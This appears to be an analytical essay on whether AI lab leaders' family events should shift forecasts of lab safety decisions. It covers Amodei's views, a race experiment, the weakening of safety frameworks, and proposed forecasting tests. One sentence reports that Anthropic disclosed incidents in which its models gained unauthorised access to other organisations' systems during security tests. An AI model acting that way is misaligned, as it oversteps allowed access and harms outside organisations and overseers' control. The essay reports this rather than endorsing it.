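Amodei has cited his father's death as a reason to want faster progress. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, and Amodei later moved from theoretical physics into biology. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in a 2025 profile for the newsletter *Big Technology*, that within a few years a better treatment had made the often fatal disease mostly curable. He also said it makes him angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down, because his father might have lived if the cure had come sooner.

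In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay leads to the deaths of people the new medicine would have saved.

Yet he was the one who called for a slowdown in September 2026. He has also proposed a regulator, modelled on the US aviation authority, that could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. The two positions are compatible. Suppose a year's delay costs *N* lives because cures arrive later, but reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by Δ*p*. With a world population of *P*, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

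Δ*p* × *P* > *N*.

If *N* is 10 million and *P* is 8 billion, the delay has to lower the risk by more than 0.125 percentage points. Shontell reports that Amodei puts the probability of doom at 10% to 25%. If doom means that everyone dies, a year's delay would need to remove only 1/200 to 1/80 of that risk. Someone who has lost a parent to a disease that soon became curable may feel the *N* deaths more keenly than other people do and still favour delay, if they believe the extra year would make AI safer.

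The research on bereaved chief executives has little bearing on Amodei. It covers people who lost a parent while running a company, and his father died about fifteen years before he co-founded Anthropic. His call for a slowdown also has more recent explanations. The researcher who accused the industry of gambling with lives had just left Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the same month Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

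## How much a life event should change a forecast about an AI lab

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a frontier lab will delay its next model for safety reasons, then learns that the lab's chief executive has had a child or lost a parent. Nobody has measured how either event affects a safety decision, so the forecaster has to use an estimate from ordinary companies and decide how much of it applies.

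### Why the findings might carry over

The first reason to apply most of the estimate is the power of founders. In the best studies, an executive's private life had its clearest effects where one person made the decisions. Ronchi and Smith studied workplaces with a single manager, and Liu and colleagues found a larger change at funds run by one manager than at funds run by a team. A lab has a large staff, but one person can still decide whether a release goes ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the safety group's advice. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, urged OpenAI to remove this power. They also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

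Lab leaders have few precedents to follow. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, but AI labs' safety frameworks typically do not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Lab leaders therefore rely heavily on judgement, and a small change in attitude matters most when a decision is close. Ronchi and Smith concluded that managers' bias operates "at the margin", determining the choice between candidates who are about equally good. Concern for a child could similarly determine whether a leader releases a model now or tests it for another month.

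An AI catastrophe would also endanger a lab leader's child, whatever the child's age. By contrast, legislators with draft-age sons opposed conscription only until their sons were too old to serve. The effect of having a child might take years to appear. Ronchi and Smith found that the daughter effect was stronger among managers with older daughters, so a leader who seems unchanged a year after a birth could still change later.

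### Why they might not

This evidence makes it plausible that a leader's change of heart would affect a safety decision. It gives much less reason to expect that the change will happen, or that it will favour caution. The estimates come from investment and acquisitions, and caution with money is weak evidence of care about safety.

The people who run AI labs are also unusual. For an executive who already believed that AI could kill everyone, the birth of a child adds one more person to protect but doesn't reveal a new danger. A leader who expects AI to cure diseases might even want to go faster after a family event. Amodei's remarks about his father's death show how that could happen, and a new parent might want the cures ready in time for the child.

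Other people can weaken the effect as well. Employees design the safety tests and interpret the results, and directors can delay a release that the chief executive wants.

Competition may matter more than an executive's life events. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

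But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was

*q* = *m* × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds),

where *m* was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With *m* at 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

Before the race, the researchers measured the players' risk appetite by having them choose between gambles. This measure did not predict who would choose Unsafe, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction, but the rival's last move did. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, though this result depended on how the researchers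 set up the analysis.

The finding about rivals was exploratory, and the players kept reacting to each other, so 1.8 is not a reliable estimate of a causal effect. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game did not measure how much players cared about anyone else. Having a child might still change how much a leader cares about others. But differences in appetite for risk made no detectable difference to how people raced, which counts against the idea that bereavement makes a lab safer by reducing its leader's appetite for risk.

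### From an effect to a forecast

The most relevant estimate of an effect on risk-taking is the 1.05-point fall in capital spending, as a share of assets, in the year after a parent's death. The standard deviation of capital spending across the bereaved companies was about 7 points, so the effect was

1.05 / 7 = 0.15 standard deviations.

Turning this into a forecast takes five assumptions:

1. A lab's caution about a decision follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the lab delays the model if its caution is above some threshold.
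2. Before hearing the news, the forecaster thinks a delay is as likely as not, which puts the threshold at the middle of the curve.
3. The event moves the whole curve towards caution without making it wider or narrower.
4. A birth has the same effect as a bereavement. No study offers a comparable estimate for births.
5. A fraction *k* of the effect on investment, measured in standard deviations, carries over to safety.

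The new forecast is then Φ(0.15*k*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the whole effect carries over, *k* is 1 and the forecast rises from 50% to 56%. If only 15% carries over, it rises to 51%.

The 15% is a judgement. A forecaster could reach it by multiplying a 60% chance that the bereavement effect is real and reflects a change in attitude, a 50% chance that such a change extends to safety, and a 50% chance that it persists despite the influence of staff, directors and rivals. Doubling the 15% to 30% would still give a forecast of only 52%.

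The size of the effect also depends on which spread it is measured against. Much of the 7-point spread comes from lasting differences between companies, such as between a mining company and a software company. In Liu and colleagues' data, company and year averages account for about three-quarters of the variation in capital spending. The remaining spread is therefore about half as wide, and the effect is about 0.30 standard deviations when measured against it.

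| What the forecaster assumes | Shift in standard deviations | An even forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole effect carries over | 0.15 | 56% |
| The whole effect, measured against the narrower spread | 0.30 | 62% |
| 15% carries over | 0.023 | 50.9% |
| 15%, measured against the narrower spread | 0.045 | 51.8% |
| 15%, with a one-in-three chance that the event favours speed instead | 0.0075 | 50.3% |

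The last row covers the possibility that a leader responds to a family event by going faster. If the effect is equally large in both directions, a one-in-three chance of this response reduces the expected shift by two-thirds.

The 1.05-point estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.0 points, so even if the whole effect carried over, the forecast in the first row could be from just above 50% to 61%.

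Acquisitions may be a better comparison, because a release, like a takeover, is a single large decision that the person at the top can refuse. The bereaved companies averaged 0.485 deals in the year before the death, and the estimated effect a year after it was a fall of 0.2025, which leaves 0.283. If deals arrive independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson model), the chance of at least one in a year is

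1 − e^(−*λ*),

where *λ* is the average number of deals. The chance falls from 38% to 25%. If only 15% of the effect carries over, *λ* falls to 0.455 and the chance to 36.5%. Real deals probably cluster at a few acquisitive companies, so the true chances are likely to be lower throughout.

This effect is larger than the one on capital spending. Applying the full effect to a 50% forecast as a change in odds would raise the chance of a cautious decision to about 66%, and applying 15% of it would raise the chance to about 52%. A forecaster who changes the forecast by ten points must therefore believe that well over half of the effect carries over, even on the more generous measures, so a change of one or two points is easier to defend.

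### Why the labs' own records cannot settle it

A simple comparison of two groups needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

cases in each group, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. For an effect of 0.15, *n* is about 700. Liu and colleagues managed with 234 pairs by comparing each company with its own past, and their result only narrowly reached significance. If 15% of the effect carries over, each group needs about 31,000 cases.

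Only twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). If half of them had a leader with a recent life event, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the two halves only if it was at least about 1.6 standard deviations, more than ten times the bereavement effect.

Counting decisions instead of labs would help less than it seems, because decisions at the same lab resemble each other. Suppose each of the twelve labs made 50 decisions, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two at the same lab. The 600 decisions would then carry about as much information as 56 independent ones (600 / (1 + 49 × 0.2)).

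### Better evidence about a lab's next decision

Internal test results are probably the most useful evidence. Poor results led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). For illustration, suppose that labs delay one release in ten, and that bad results come before 60% of the delays but only 10% of the releases that go ahead. Bad results would then raise the chance of a delay from 10% to 40%. A life event strong enough to move a 50% forecast to 51% would raise that 10% chance to only about 10.4%. However, outsiders often learn the results only when the lab announces its decision.

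Written rules are easier to see. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. In August 2026 the company announced that its upcoming Astra system might have reached that level in cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes that month's pause in training and the shift of resources to safety. A forecaster who knew the rule would have expected something like this response, although the break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI another reason to act. By then the company was also rewriting the framework.

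Labs often change their safety rules, and usually loosen them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks across twelve revisions. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. The earlier versions contained about 540 commitments, so these changes affected more than four in ten of them.

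The companies' announcements are a poor guide to these changes. The companies did not spell out 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates research. Language models did much of the classification for Zhu's study, and no second person classified the changes independently. But other models reclassified a sample and also found that most changes were weakenings. A forecaster should therefore compare the current rules with the previous version rather than rely on the announcements.

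The law now gives these documents more force. California requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to send each update to regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices meet both sets of requirements. But companies can still change their frameworks if they explain why. Zhu found no fall in unannounced changes after the California law took effect in January 2026, though that comparison included only eight revisions.

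The precision of a promise may matter as much as who makes it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 points drawn from promises they had made to the US government. The average score was 53% overall, but only 17% on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a low score may reflect secrecy about security rather than a broken promise. They also found much of the wording too vague to show what would count as keeping the promises.

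The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and companies that signed early also scored higher. These patterns don't help much in comparing the leading labs, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the group and signed in the first round.

Commercial pressure helps explain which promises labs drop. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that these same four developers had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's clause about rivals' safeguards, which Fortune (2025) quoted, is one such condition. A competitor's recent release is therefore a reason to expect less caution, as in the race experiment. The reviewers' evidence ended in early June 2026, so it does not cover OpenAI's pause that summer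 or its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Outside testing could become a better guide than any of these. In March 2026 the research group METR ran the first embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access to a lab's internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the pilots so far as short and narrow, with few evaluators. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting more. If evaluators could publish their findings before a release, forecasters would have the test results they now lack.

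### A test that researchers could run

Researchers could find out which of this evidence improves forecasts by registering predictions before the labs decide:

1. Write questions about decisions due in the next year, each with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. One might ask whether a lab will release a named model by its announced date. Another might ask whether the next revision of a lab's framework will weaken more commitments than it strengthens, judged by Zhu's coding rules.
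2. Give every forecaster the same file on the lab's rules, its past decisions and its rivals. Choose half of them at random to receive an extra page about the leader's family, containing only what the leader has said in public. Do the same separately with a page of safety-test results.
3. Publish the forecasts with a date stamp before each decision, and allow no later changes.
4. Score each forecast as (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

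OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Forecasters could also predict whether OpenAI will publish such a document by a given date.

Recording forecasts in advance matters because people can explain almost any decision afterwards by pointing out that the executive is a new parent. They could attribute a delay to protectiveness or a hasty release to distraction.

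Researchers could use the scores to identify strong evidence fairly quickly. If a page of test results correctly moved forecasts from 50% to 75%, they would need about 95 independent decisions for an 80% chance of showing that it helped. If a page about the leader's family correctly moved forecasts from 50% to 51%, they would need almost 80,000. But they could measure how far the family page moved forecasts before any outcomes were known. If it moved the average forecast by 15 points, the forecasters would almost certainly be overreacting.

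Measuring the effect of parenthood itself would require a different study, which could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's race so that a setback also takes money from people outside the game. Expectant parents would play once during pregnancy and again after the birth, and a comparison group whose babies were due several months later would play on the same dates. The study would need about 280 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, assuming each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The players would not be chief executives and the stakes would be small, but forecasters would no longer have to guess whether becoming a parent makes people less willing to endanger others when a rival is gaining on them.
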